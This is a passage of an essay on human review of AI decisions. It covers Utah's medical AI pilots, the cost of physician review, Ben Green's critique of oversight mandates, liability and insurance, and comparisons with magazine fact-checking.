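Independence is also a concern at the state level. Utah's AI office aims both to protect the public and to foster innovation (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*), and it has a stake in the success of pilots it helped arrange. The agency that regulates the industry must also approve each pilot. The office gets its monthly reports on the acne pilot from the company, though vetted outside auditors can also receive data. The state's medical board objected to the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing promised the board a larger part in future oversight (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Board members then helped develop the acne pilot, the AI office's director told KSL.

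These steps come in a similar order to those in newsrooms, but nobody in newsrooms had to show that the unchecked stories were sound. *Canadian Business* learned that its narrow check was a bad idea only because its checkers felt uneasy about it. It could have fully checked 100 stories alongside the narrow check and counted the errors the narrow check missed.

Nolla also has a financial reason to reduce review. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on a case, each review costs $12.50, while patients pay $4.99 a month. The plan depends on the state's willingness to refuse the next stage when the company most wants it.

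### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as spotting a system's mistakes and knowing when to override it. The requirement then does little to reduce errors but makes officials and the public more comfortable with a flawed system. It can also shift blame from the agency that bought the system, or the company that built it, to the employee who approved the output.

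In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court required a written warning about the score's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. These safeguards protect defendants only if judges can discount a score without having seen how it was calculated. A compliance specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* raised a similar concern, complaining that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

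The best argument for requiring review is that reviewers sometimes do the job well, as they did with dictated medical notes. Full review at the start of a pilot can also reveal that a system is not good enough to use. Without the requirement, some firms would keep using a flawed system and save the reviewer's salary.

Green's proposal leaves room for this reply. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works, then submit both findings to public review. The dispute is therefore mainly about who has to prove what. His criticism of Article 14 is strong if companies can comply with training and a stop button, and weaker if regulators make them measure how many errors their reviewers catch. It applies least to the early part of the Utah pilot, where the physicians' disagreements can stop the expansion.

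### Does liability keep people checking?

Fear of libel helped to sustain checking at magazines, and Utah has tried to preserve a similar pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The licensing agency waives certain rules for the pilot, but injured patients can still sue. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the same protection in an agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medication.

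For acne, the threat of liability is probably too small to justify paying for full review. Suppose one prescription in 20 is wrong and a physician catches 80 percent of those errors. At $12.50 per review, the company spends about $312 for each error it prevents. An ordinary error costs the company far less than that, because a patient whose cream doesn't work will usually cancel the subscription rather than sue. The pilot's conditions do more than liability to keep the physicians in place.

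Libel was also easier for the injured person to detect than many AI errors are. Someone whom a magazine defamed could read the article, recognise the falsehood and identify the publisher, while a job applicant whom software wrongly ranked last may never find out. Even so, the threat of a libel verdict did not guarantee good decisions. *Rolling Stone* faced that threat and employed a checker, but its editors still published "A Rape on Campus". In 2016 a jury ordered the magazine, its publisher and the article's writer to pay $3 million to a university administrator.

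European law is moving toward what Catalini and colleagues recommend, at least for physical injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. Because it covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, makers of medical software have a reason to test and review its output more than a year and a half before Article 14 applies to them. The directive does not cover a refused loan or a lost job, which are among the most likely harms from the systems in Annex III.

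Insurance could spread the pressure more evenly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* includes an insurance policy among the documents applicants submit. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes can demand a minimum level of review and compare error rates across many clients. But it will care about errors that lead to claims, as magazines cared about stories that might lead to lawsuits, so small mistakes that nobody reports would still go unchecked.
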